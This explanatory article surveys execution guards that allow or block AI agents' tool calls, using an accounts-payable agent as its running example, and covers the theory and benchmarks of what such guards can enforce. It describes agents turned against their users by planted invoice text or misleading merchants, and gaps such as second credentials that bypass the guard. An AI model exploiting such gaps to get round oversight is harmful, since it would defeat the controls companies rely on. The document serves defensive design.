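# What intent-blind execution guards cannot catch in agentic AI systems

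## How an execution guard checks an agent's actions

An execution guard is a program that allows or blocks each action an AI agent tries to take, according to fixed rules. The agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and calling tools, which are ordinary software such as a payment service, a mail client, or a database. Each tool call is a request that names one action and supplies its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. The guard checks the call before it takes effect, and always gives the same verdict for the same call and stored records.

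A separate program checks the agent's actions partly because a model may not follow its instructions. Rhodes and Kang (2026) point out in *Proof of Execution* that a document or a tool's output can corrupt a language model's plan without visibly changing the model, so they place the control at the point where a proposed action becomes a lasting effect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a simple guard of this kind for an airline's booking system. Before a tool call changes a booking, the guard reads the relevant database record and checks the call against one written rule, such as whether the reservation is eligible for cancellation. It then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The guard does not write to the database or call another model.

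The trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results. A guard works from only part of the trace, plus whatever it can read of its surroundings, such as a clock or a customer file. Together these form the guard's view, and the guard cannot act on anything outside it.

The example throughout is an accounts-payable agent that pays a company's suppliers. It must match each invoice to a purchase order, then obtain approval, then pay. The company allows at most $1,000 per payment and $5,000 per day. Its finance system issues a one-time token for each payment it schedules, valid for one hour and only for that invoice, payee and amount. The guard in front of the payment service therefore runs three checks.

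### Order: the sequencing check

A sequencing check lets a step run only after the required earlier steps have completed. It takes the requested step and the invoice number as input, and it stores a graph of steps, here match → approve → pay, along with a list of finished steps for each invoice. When a call arrives, the guard checks that every step leading into the requested one is on that invoice's list. If any is missing, it blocks the call. Otherwise it lets the call through and adds the step to the list once the tool reports success. Each invoice needs its own list because, with one list for the whole session, approving a $40 stationery bill would also allow payment of every other invoice.

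American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes the same idea under the name "Tool Sequence Guardrails". Its workflow has four steps: verify identity, validate the account, approve the transaction, and execute the transfer. If the agent requests the transfer before the approval is complete, the guard rejects the request and returns a structured message identifying the missing step. The agent can then complete that step, change its plan, or hand the case to someone else. Teams set the prerequisites and the limits on repeated attempts in a configuration file, so changing the workflow need not require new code. American Express describes a design pattern and reports no measurements of it.

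*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a stricter version. The task is a fixed sequence of named states (load the data, validate it, calculate, write the report). Each state permits exactly one tool, and the agent cannot advance until the tool's output has the right shape and type. The agent has almost no choice about the order of steps, which suits a monthly report better than a conversation with a customer.

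Where a guard checks an action matters as much as what it requires. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested agents on simulated banking requests in which the agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing any record. One design enforced this through a state machine that first inferred which phase the conversation had reached. When the state machine misclassified the phase, the agent could write to the database without verifying the customer. The researchers then attached the same precondition to the write tools themselves, so the check no longer depended on the inferred phase. Unauthorised writes fell to 0 of 467, and task success held up.

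### Quantity: the ceiling

A ceiling is a limit on a counted quantity, such as money, calls or records, per action or per period. The guard can enforce the $1,000 limit per payment without a record of earlier payments, since it only compares two numbers. The $5,000 daily limit needs a counter, and if that counter includes only completed payments, spending can exceed the limit. Suppose the total is $4,500 and two requests for $400 arrive together. The guard approves both because either one alone would bring the total to $4,900, and the day's total reaches $5,300.

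The remedy is to reserve money before spending it. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, sets out the bookkeeping in a draft specification. A shared store keeps the total budget, the amount already consumed and the amount in reserve, and computes

remaining = total − consumed − reserved.

A payment then passes through these steps:

1. In one indivisible transaction, the store tests that the amount is positive and no larger than the remainder, and adds it to the reserve.
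2. Immediately before the call goes out to the payment service, the store tests again that the authority is still valid, and moves the amount from reserved to consumed.
3. The result comes back as executed or as indeterminate. The amount stays consumed either way.

With this counter, only $100 remains when the second $400 request arrives, so the guard blocks it. The first step requires a positive amount because a request to pay minus $500 would otherwise increase the budget.

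When a payment service times out, the result is indeterminate because nobody knows yet whether the money left. Under Schrock's rule, the store returns the amount to the budget only on proof that the call never reached the service. A company can therefore lose the use of part of its daily budget because of a payment that never happened. Schrock accepts that loss as safer than letting the agent use the same spending authority twice.

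### Repetition: the replay check

A replay check accepts each authorisation only once, and only before it expires. Requests can be repeated without an attacker, for example when a timeout triggers a retry, two workers pick up the same job, or an engineer re-runs yesterday's log to find a bug.

The best-documented case is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 for agents that shop on a user's behalf. The agent carries a mandate, a signed credential that authorises a purchase. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, examined the first version and argued that signatures and expiry dates did not stop an agent from using the same mandate repeatedly before it expired, or from using it with a different merchant. Their own verifier puts every request through four tests:

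1. The signature must be valid.
2. The mandate must be younger than a set age, 60 seconds in their default design.
3. A hash of the actual circumstances (task, agent, merchant and scope) must equal the hash inside the signed mandate.
4. The mandate's nonce, a number unique to it, must be absent from a shared registry, and the verifier writes it there in the same operation.

The registry checks for a nonce and records it in a single operation, so two simultaneous requests cannot both pass with the same nonce. It can safely delete each nonce after the maximum age of a mandate, because the second test then rejects the mandate anyway. Memory use therefore stays at about 12 megabytes at 10,000 transactions per second.

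In simulation against a mock merchant, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks. The full version stopped all of them and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request. This perfect score is not very surprising, because the attacks consisted of the same repeats and redirections that the rules define as violations. Lan and colleagues learned more by removing one mechanism at a time. The nonce alone stopped repeats but let a mandate through to the wrong merchant, while the context hash alone stopped redirections but let repeats through. This is why the finance system in the accounts-payable example ties each token to one invoice, payee and amount.

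AP2's second version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, from April 2026, added defences against replay but also introduced a harder case, the open mandate. A closed mandate covers one specific checkout, while an open mandate states constraints and lets the agent fill in the details after the user has left, so one open mandate could back several purchases. The specification forbids the shopping agent to present a further open mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the previous one. But this rule addresses the agent, which the same specification treats as a potential attacker. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of v0.2, instead gives the duty to verifiers, which must reject expired or repeated closed mandates and may let an open mandate fund several purchases only where its recurrence and budget terms permit. Only the verifiers' rule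 is an execution guard in the sense used here, because the specification's rule is an instruction that depends on the agent's compliance.

### Four payment requests

By mid-afternoon, the accounts-payable agent has spent $3,900 of its $5,000 daily budget, and nothing is in reserve. It now makes four requests in this order.

| Request | Steps completed | Day's total if paid | Token | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
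| Invoice A, $480 | match, approve | $4,380 | fresh, unused | allowed |
| Invoice B, $300 | match | $4,680 | fresh, unused | blocked: approval missing |
| Invoice C, $700 | match, approve | $5,080 | fresh, unused | blocked: over the daily ceiling |
| Invoice A again, $480 | match, approve | $4,860 | already used | blocked: replay |

For the first request, the guard finds that both earlier steps are on invoice A's list, the amount is under $1,000, the day's budget has enough left, and the token matches the invoice and has not expired. In a single transaction, it marks the token as used and reserves $480. It then moves the $480 from reserved to consumed and sends the payment.

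Each of the other requests fails exactly one check. The agent repeats its request for invoice A after a slow response, and this repeat would pass the order and amount checks but fails because its token has already been used. The three refusals don't change the counter or the tokens, so an agent that asked too early for invoice B can get the approval and resubmit the same request within the hour, without a new token. Invoice C has to wait for the next day and a new token, or for someone with the authority to raise the ceiling.

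### The checks in a written specification

*Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) combines all three checks in one document. It is an Internet-Draft dated 3 August 2026, the first version of a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates them. The proposal is experimental and has a single author. The same team wrote a reference implementation, and there is no evidence yet of an independent one. The draft is useful here because it states precisely what such a guard does.

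A person or organisation with authority signs a "program", a graph of up to 256 steps without loops. Each step specifies either one exact action or a fixed profile of acceptable actions. It also lists the earlier steps it depends on, the number of times it may run, and a fixed amount to deduct from one or more budgets. The whole program has an expiry time and limits on the total number of attempts and how many can be in progress at once. For each call, the guard checks only whether that exact step is reachable now and within all remaining limits.

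A step can end as committed or as proven not committed, and each later step lists which of these outcomes unlocks it. In the accounts-payable case, a company could permit a cheque only if the bank transfer has provably failed, and a timeout alone would not unlock any later step. To prevent replay, the store gives every attempt an identifier and never accepts that identifier again, even if the attempt was cancelled before it reached any outside service. The draft's refusal codes include one for an unreachable step, one for an exhausted budget and one for an identifier already in use, which closely match the three blocked payments above.

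Every program also contains a fixed statement of its own limits, which the signature covers. The statement restricts the guard's verdict to reachability, attempt budgets and concurrency. It excludes intent, safety, the truth of effects, and complete mediation, which would mean that every route to an effect passes through the guard. The program includes a hash of the objective, a short fingerprint of its text. A guard can use the hash to detect that someone has altered the objective, but not to tell whether the steps serve it. Schrock adds that the signature does not show that the signer understood what the program was for.

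### Four meanings of "intent"

The word causes trouble in this field because writers use it for at least four things.

The user's purpose, in this case a company's, is to pay for goods that it ordered and received, at the agreed price. The agent's goal is whatever the model is actually pursuing at a given step, and a misread instruction or a sentence planted in an invoice can make it differ from the company's purpose. The scope of the authorisation is the set of written limits, such as $1,000 per payment or a list of permitted merchants. The effect in the world is that the money arrives in a supplier's account or a fraudster's.

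AP2's documents describe checking a purchase against the user's intent, but they use "intent" to mean scope. In AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the user signs constraints, for example on acceptable items and merchants, and the verifier evaluates each one against the final purchase. Any constraint the verifier does not recognise counts as a failure. This check is strict about scope but does not test purpose. In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks for one camera at no more than $50. Misleading terms from the merchant lead the agent to draft a mandate with an $80 ceiling, and the user, who sees the extra $30 described as headroom for the checkout, signs it. When the merchant charges $80, every signature is valid and the price is within the ceiling, although the mandate no longer matched the user's purpose when the user signed it.

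The three checks in the accounts-payable guard all operate on scope. They track real-world effects only indirectly. The sequencing check relies on a tool's report that a step succeeded, and the ceiling counts what the agent attempted to spend, which Schrock says does not prove that money changed hands. The guard is intent-blind in the sense that it decides without any information about the user's purpose, the agent's goal or the meaning of an action's content. An invoice for goods that never arrived gets the same verdict as an honest one if the amounts, records and token are the same.

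Lan and colleagues describe the same limit in their work on replay. They write that if someone has manipulated a legitimate agent, their verifier cannot prevent the agent from obtaining a valid mandate and using it for a malicious purpose.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The guard provides useful guarantees. Every payment that goes through it has a recorded match and a recorded approval, the day's charges never exceed $5,000, and no token can be used for more than one payment. These guarantees don't depend on how capable or honest the model is. If a malicious invoice turns the accounts-payable agent against the company, the agent still cannot skip the approval or exceed the daily limit. Rhodes and Kang say their system limits what a manipulated agent can do but does not prevent the manipulation.

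The system seals each decision and each effect into a signed record. The paper proves that anyone who produces a valid-looking record of a forbidden execution must have forged a signature, broken a hash function or benefited from a failure in the deployment. The first two are very unlikely with modern cryptography. The third depends on how a company runs its computers, so a proof cannot rule it out.

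The deployment has to route every payment through the guard. If the agent also has a password for the bank's website, the three checks apply only to the payments it sends through the guard. Rhodes and Kang therefore give the credentials for making changes only to the component that carries out permitted actions, not to the agent. Even then, the guard checks only the calls it receives, so a tool that runs arbitrary code can perform many actions once the guard approves a single call.

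Schrock requires all servers that can spend from a budget to keep a single shared counter in the same store. If two servers each track a $5,000 limit separately, they can together allow $10,000 in spending. Exchanging totals every few minutes does not solve this, because the servers can still exceed the limit between exchanges. A company whose servers cannot share a counter may claim only a limit per server.

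The records have to come from somewhere other than the agent. If the agent can mark an invoice as approved by saying so, the sequencing check confirms only that the agent said so. Schrock's draft therefore does not accept a caller's own claim that an action matches its profile as evidence, and requires a separate verifier to authenticate the claim. Clock errors are a less serious problem, but they can make the guard reject valid tokens if its clock runs fast or accept expired ones if it runs slow. Lan and colleagues suggest a tolerance of about five seconds.

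Complete routing is probably the hardest of these conditions to confirm from inside the system, because a payment that bypasses the guard leaves no entry in the guard's records. Schrock says that a deployment with a second credential or a second path to the payment service must not claim to enforce the whole program, even if the program's signature is valid.

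## What a guard can enforce in principle

The three checks in the accounts-payable guard all enforce what computer scientists call safety properties. An agent breaks a rule of this kind at a definite step, and nothing that happens later undoes the violation. For example, if the company pays an invoice without approval, it has broken the rule even if someone signs the approval an hour later.

In symbols, let P be the set of traces that comply with a rule, and let x≤n stand for the first n steps of a trace x. P is a safety property if

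for every trace x outside P, there is some n such that no trace beginning with x≤n belongs to P.

The opening stretch x≤n is a bad prefix. For the sequencing check, a bad prefix is any trace that ends with the payment of an invoice that had no prior approval. For the ceiling, it is a trace whose payments for one day have just passed $5,000, and for the replay check, it is a trace in which the same token is used for two payments. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't mean that the rule protects anyone. For example, a rule that the agent must never pay a supplier in Norway is a safety property.

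### A monitor that can only stop a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps as they happen and has a single remedy, which is to stop the program before a step that would break the policy. Three constraints follow from the monitor's position:

1. The monitor watches one run. The policy must therefore be a test that each run passes or fails by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
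2. The monitor cannot know the future, and the program might halt at any moment. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop it now, even where a later step would have put things right. So no continuation of a rejected run may count as acceptable.
3. The monitor has to act after finitely many steps. Every unacceptable run must therefore have a finite opening that is already unacceptable.

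Any policy that meets these constraints is a safety property, so no such monitor can enforce any other kind of policy, however much computing power it has.

Rules about who may open which file pass the test, because a run violates them at the moment of a forbidden access. The policy "nobody waits forever for the printer" fails it, because however long someone has waited, their turn might still come next, so no finite stretch of waiting is a bad prefix.

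Unlike Schneider's monitor, which stops the program, an execution guard blocks a single call and lets the agent continue. Schneider considered this variation and found that giving a monitor the choice to notify the program of a violation instead of stopping it does not let the monitor enforce any more policies. Several monitors in a row enforce all of their policies at once, so the accounts-payable guard can run its checks separately. When a monitor cannot enforce a policy exactly, it can enforce a stricter safety property instead, but it then stops some acceptable runs as well, and in the extreme case it blocks everything.

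### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) analysed monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that these monitors, called edit automata, can enforce strictly more than safety properties. The method works like a database transaction. The monitor holds the program's actions in a buffer, signals to the program that they have succeeded, and releases them once the whole sequence complies with the policy.

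This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, where an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite openings comply. Whenever the run so far complies, the monitor can release the actions in its buffer. If the whole run complies, this happens infinitely often, so every action is eventually released. Otherwise it stops at some point, and the monitor holds back every action after the last compliant opening.

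*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" to show how much of this advantage depends on being able to delay an action. The policy is not a safety property, because any unconfirmed payment might still be confirmed later. An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment in the buffer until the agent confirms. A guard that must decide on an irreversible payment when the request arrives either blocks it, which obstructs an agent that would have confirmed, or allows it, which breaks the policy if the agent never confirms.

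The accounts-payable guard can buffer a payment until a confirmation arrives only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment having been made. If the agent writes the confirmation, say by filing a form, the guard can hold the payment until the form arrives. If the confirmation is the supplier's acknowledgement that the money has arrived, holding the payment prevents the confirmation, so neither is ever sent. Ligatti and colleagues recognise this problem with email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to actually send it. They add that some actions have a different effect if delayed, and that a monitor may lack the secret keys it would need to insert an action.

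Delaying actions isn't always enough to enforce a policy, even when the delay is harmless. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the agent always starts paying the next invoice before it confirms the last payment. The agent eventually confirms every payment, but from the first payment on, at least one is always unconfirmed. A buffer that releases only complete batches, in their original order, therefore never releases anything. Ligatti and colleagues make this point with a program that opens and closes resources. An edit automaton can enforce "close whatever you open" on that program only if there is a single resource.

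### Harm by omission

A guard can block an act but cannot compel one. Schneider illustrates this with a seller and a customer. Once the customer has paid, a guard can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service. It cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can comply by doing nothing.

An accounts-payable agent can do harm by not acting. It might leave an approved invoice unpaid until the supplier stops delivering, or read a warning about a forged invoice and not pass it on. The guard receives no call to check in either case, so stricter rules on payments would not help.

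Adding a deadline turns such a duty into a safety property. "Pay every approved invoice eventually" has no bad prefix, but if payment is due within 30 days, any trace in which 30 days have passed since the approval without a payment is a bad prefix. A program with access to the records can check for this.

A monitor that can check a rule may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider considered a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. The rule is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because preventing a violation would require stopping time. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit. Basin (2012) later refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

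The company therefore has two ways to use a deadline. With a 30-day rule, a program can report on day 31 that an invoice is overdue, which is useful but comes after the breach. Alternatively, the company can let the agent make at most ten other payments while an approved invoice is overdue, and the guard can enforce this limit by blocking the eleventh. This makes paying the invoice a condition for continuing with other payments, so it works only if the agent keeps trying to make them. If the agent stops working, it doesn't break the limit, and the invoice stays unpaid until a person or a scheduled program pays it. Such a program would need its own authority to spend money, which a guard that only allows and blocks actions doesn't have.

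### The exact boundary for agents

Schneider's result gives an outer limit on what a guard can enforce, and Ray gives an exact limit for guards that decide before an irreversible action takes effect. Such a guard knows the history of effects and the action the agent proposes, and Ray requires it to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that no sequence of proposals, however hostile, leads to a trace with a bad prefix. Transparency means that the guard never blocks or alters any action of an agent whose proposals all comply. Without transparency the problem would be trivial, because a guard that blocks everything is sound.

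The theorem uses four pieces of notation:

- T is the set of tests that the guard's rule language allows on an action's data, such as whether two account numbers are equal or whether a counter is below a limit.
- Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no predicates whose answers come from outside the guard. The theorem assumes that these answers are correct.
- Good(P) is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix of the policy P.
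- RA[T; Π] is the class of policies whose good traces a deterministic register automaton can recognise with those tests and predicates. A register automaton is a program with a fixed set of states, a few memory slots for data, and counters, for example one for each payee.

Ray's Theorem 1 then reads, for any policy P that at least one trace satisfies:

a deterministic guard with tests T and predicates Π can enforce P ⟺ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

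One half of the proof constructs a guard that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly the actions that would take the automaton into a rejecting state.

The other half explains why a guard can enforce only safety properties. Suppose that P is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite trace x such that every finite opening of x is also the opening of some compliant trace. Let the agent propose the steps of x one by one. At each step, the history and the proposal match those of some compliant trace, so a transparent guard must allow the step. It therefore allows all of x and is not sound. Ray shows that this remains true even if the guard can toss coins or replace a proposed action with another one.

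The assumption about Π matters a great deal. One of Ray's examples is an email assistant that must never send personal information to a recipient outside an approved list. This rule is a safety property, and a guard can enforce it if someone correctly tells the guard whether the text contains personal information. The accounts-payable rule "never pay for goods that have not arrived" is also a safety property, with the same form as the rule about approvals. The guard in the example fails to enforce it only because nobody tells the guard whether the goods arrived. In practice, such answers often have to come from a semantic judge, whose error rate varies widely between models.

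In principle, a guard's rules can cover an entire trace of any length. Existing systems fall well short of that. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

### Checking the rules before using them

A guard can also fail because its rules are badly written. A mistyped condition can leave a rule that never applies, so the person writing the rules might want to check whether they can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every rule set if the rule language has two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so an algorithm that answered the question could also determine whether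 an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Many practical rules avoid the problem. Ray describes a fragment in which counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the counter for one payee doesn't affect the rules for another. The analysis is then finite, because a counter's exact value stops mattering once it passes the highest limit in any rule, and following a single payee is enough to find a violation of a per-payee rule. The problem is in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, although the time may still grow exponentially. The fragment includes spending caps per recipient, daily quotas with a trustworthy clock, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes the agent's permission.

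Small additions can take a rule outside the fragment. "Total refunds may not exceed total payments" compares two counters, and the difference between them can fall even though both only rise. Schrock's reserve also falls when a payment provably never reached the bank. But a fixed budget keeps that reserve within bounds, so an analyst could in principle still check all of its values. The impossibility result applies only to counters with no upper bound, and only to analyzing rules in advance. While the agent is working, the guard looks up the current counters and applies the next test.

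### The observation limit

A guard that lacks a correct answer to "did the goods arrive?" must rely on what its view contains. If an honest invoice and a fraudulent one produce identical views, a deterministic guard must pay both or refuse both, however elaborate its rules.

Usually the views are similar without being identical, and a short calculation shows what the guard can then achieve. Let q₀(v) be the probability of view v when the action is harmless, and q₁(v) its probability when the action is harmful. Let b(v) be the probability that the guard blocks when it has view v, which is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic guard. Then

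false-block rate = Σ b(v) q₀(v)

miss rate = 1 − Σ b(v) q₁(v)

and adding the two gives

miss rate + false-block rate = 1 − Σ b(v) [q₁(v) − q₀(v)].

The guard makes the last sum as large as possible by blocking exactly those views that are more likely under harm than under harmless behaviour. The value of the sum is then the total variation distance D between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no view in common. Every guard therefore satisfies

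miss rate + false-block rate ≥ 1 − D.

If D is 0.1 and the company tolerates false blocks on 5% of honest invoices, the miss rate is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.05, or 85%.

An invented example shows where such numbers might come from. The only relevant information available to the guard is whether the supplier's bank account is new. The account is new for 5% of honest invoices and 15% of fraudulent ones, so D is 0.1. A deterministic guard has four possible rules.

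| Rule | False-block rate | Miss rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Block new accounts | 5% | 85% | 90% |
| Block old accounts | 95% | 15% | 110% |
| Block everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Blocking new accounts reaches the limit exactly. Of 1,000 honest invoices and 20 fraudulent ones, the guard stops about 50 honest invoices and 3 fraudulent ones. To stop half the fraud, the guard would have to block all new accounts and a random 41% of the old ones, which would block 44% of honest invoices.

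That last figure is higher than the 40% that the inequality alone would permit, because the inequality is exact only for some combinations of error rates. Ray gives the exact trade-off for each miss rate. The best rule ranks views by how much more likely they are under harm than under harmless behaviour, and blocks from the top down, with a coin toss at the threshold if necessary. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in hypothesis testing. No combination of rules or judges working from the same view can do better.

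The calculation covers a single decision. If a guard misses 5% of harmful actions, its errors are independent, and an agent attempts 20 harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Blocking may also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a guard and whose judges have identical error rates. After a block, one system ends its task safely, while the other may propose a new violation. A guard that must prevent all harm has to keep blocking in the second system and so refuses more harmless actions. This difference can't be detected from unguarded runs, so measuring how many harmless actions a guard refuses in use requires running the agent with the guard in place.

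### Whether intent is "undecidable"

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an execution guard that first translates each request into a standard form. For example, a sentence asking to deploy the payments service to production and two differently worded tool calls for the same deployment all become the same record, with the same hash. The translation drops the agent's reasoning and stated justification. The guard computes its verdict from the resulting record (A), the policy (P) and the system state (S). According to Fatmi's lemma on the "undecidability of intent correctness", no procedure that uses only A, P and S can distinguish a correct intent from an incorrect one.

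The argument depends on cases where two different intents lead to the same record. For example, a service notice and a bulk marketing message can reach the mail system as identical calls. To tell them apart, a procedure would have to return two different answers for the same input.

Fatmi's argument is good, but it supports a conclusion other than undecidability. A problem is undecidable when every input has a definite answer but no algorithm gets all of the answers right. In Fatmi's case, the input doesn't determine the answer. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't work out the answer from the record, but a one-line program could if the record had one more field containing the missing fact. Ray's result about rule sets with two counters is a true case of undecidability. Fatmi's lemma is the observation limit with D equal to 0, and Fatmi himself describes the limit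 as architectural, not algorithmic.

The lemma is also slightly too strong. Its proof sketch considers a procedure that reads only A, but the guard also reads S, and in Fatmi's design human approvals enter through S. If the approver knows what each message is for and approves only the service notice, the two requests have the same A but a different S, so a deterministic guard can allow one and block the other. The argument does hold when neither the request nor the state reflects the difference in purpose.

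Translating requests into a standard form lets the guard give the same verdict on the same action, however an agent phrases it. But the translation also discards information, which, by Ray's theorem, cannot improve the best possible error rates and may worsen them.

### Policies about sets of runs

A guard cannot enforce some policies even if it sees every action in full. Ligatti and colleagues mention a policy that the cryptographic keys a program uses across all its runs should be uniformly distributed. Any one run may use key 7, and the policy is violated only if too many runs do, so no single run violates it by itself. Clarkson and Schneider later named such policies hyperproperties. They classify whole sets of traces as good or bad, rather than individual traces as a safety property does.

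A guard that keeps records across sessions can enforce some hyperproperties. If it has stored the last 10,000 keys, it can block key 7 once that key has come up suspiciously often, because the 10,000 sessions now form one long trace. Other hyperproperties compare what happened with what would have happened. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the agent would have written the same message had the secret been different, and no log contains that other run. Noninterference is a strict version of the requirement that messages not reveal secrets.

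Schneider's analysis also shows that blocking more runs can violate a policy against information leaks, though it can never violate a safety property. The set of all conceivable runs leaks nothing, because every value of one variable occurs with every value of the other. Removing some of those runs can create a correlation that lets someone infer one value from the other. So a guard cannot simply err on the side of blocking. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter safety property, such as "send no messages after reading a file", which also stops harmless messages.

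### What a richer view changes

For single decisions, letting the guard read more is a good response to the observation limit. Ray proves that adding information to the guard's view, without removing any, never makes the best trade-off worse. The addition helps only if it separates harmful from harmless cases at the error rates the company cares about.

Suppose the warehouse scans incoming goods and the guard can look up the scan. A scan is missing for 2% of honest invoices, because somebody was slow to enter it, and for 92% of fraudulent ones. On this record alone, D is 0.9. A guard that blocks every invoice without a scan stops about 20 of 1,000 honest invoices and 18 of 20 fraudulent ones. When it could check only the age of the bank account, it stopped 50 honest invoices and 3 fraudulent ones. The guard still has no information about anyone's purpose, but it catches most of the fraud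 because this kind of fraud leaves a different record in the warehouse.

Ray tested whether showing a judge the source of an instruction improves its verdicts, using tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that use tools. The two cases in each of 123 pairs had the same action and identically worded instructions, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge that reads only the action can do no better than chance on these pairs, because the action is the same in both cases. When the source was visible, the best of three small models rated the unauthorised case as riskier in about 97% of pairs, but the smallest model still performed at chance.

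A company can add a fact to the guard's view only if the fact exists somewhere and the agent cannot write it. The warehouse scan meets both conditions for goods that the company pays for on delivery. If a supplier asks for payment in advance, the guard has to decide before the scan exists, and it can at most read evidence about whether the supplier is likely to deliver.

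## How much real policy fits into fixed rules

The warehouse scan works as a fixed rule because someone has decided what to check and there is a record to check it against. Written policies are often vaguer. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined one kind, the instruction files that software developers write for coding agents, and measured how much of their content a program could enforce.

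These files came from 64 popular public projects and were split into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 are policies, meaning they require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest describe the project. Language models sorted the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100.

| What a program needs to decide the policy | Example | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of meaning | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" | 17% |
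| The contents of a file | "Prefer const over let" | 38% |
| One command, file access or connection | "Never push to main directly" | 29% |
| A history of several events | "Run the full test suite before committing" | 16% |

A program could observe violations of 83% of the policies, but most of those 1,127 policies don't contain enough information to write the check. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" is an ordinary sequencing check once somebody has worked out which command runs the full suite. Of the observable policies, 26.4% are complete as written, 64.2% depend on facts about the project, and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Among the policies that need a history, 95% depend on such context. Combining these figures leaves about 80 of the 1,361 policies, or 6%, that are complete as written and can be checked without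 reading file contents.

Someone can often supply the missing context in advance. Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent read each project and write rules for the 607 policies that concern single events or histories. It produced rules that compiled for all of them, at about three cents per policy, but compiling shows only that a rule is well formed. In a later test, another model wrote rules for a sample of the same policies, and some of those rules were too narrow or too broad.

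These are coding rules, not a sample of harms. A preference for one keyword over another counts as much as a ban on deleting customer data, so we can't conclude that 17% of harm escapes fixed rules. A company's payment policy could contain a quite different mix of rules, and any survey of written policies leaves out the harms that nobody thought to write a policy about.

### Rules that a database can answer

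*Reason Less, Verify More* tests an airline guard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The guard is a favourable case for fixed rules because the booking database contains the facts needed to check them. The airline's booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the written policy forbids. Without a guard, 78% of the agent's failures left a wrong record in the database and produced no error message.

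The researchers wrote four such checks, which they call gates, covering eligibility for cancellation, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and reading a record before changing it. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% on 50 tasks attempted five times each. In fifteen new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Success depends on the final state of the database, so blocking a forbidden change can keep the task from failing as well as enforce the policy. The later GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that the researchers did not repeat.

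The cancellation gate provided nearly all the benefit. It blocked 161 calls in the audit, and the agent should not have made any of them. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, of which 40 were legitimate. Both gates are deterministic, which makes the baggage gate's mistakes repeatable but no less common. When the researchers removed one gate at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate.

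The cancellation gate was especially useful in a task where the customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, and agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking from the database, so the customer's story has no effect on it.

In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already block forbidden changes, the gates did not improve results. The airline result may also be somewhat inflated, since the researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks.

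### Compiling a written policy

Four gates cover only part of an airline's policy, and a person had to write each one. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automated most of this work with a compiler that has four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules that block certain tools under a certain condition. It must pick the condition from a fixed list, which a person prepares for each domain. The model does this five times.
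3. A program compares each proposed rule with the tools' published descriptions and repairs or rejects rules that could not work. It then keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

While the agent works, the gate makes its decisions without a language model. It takes its facts from tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores anything the agent claims.

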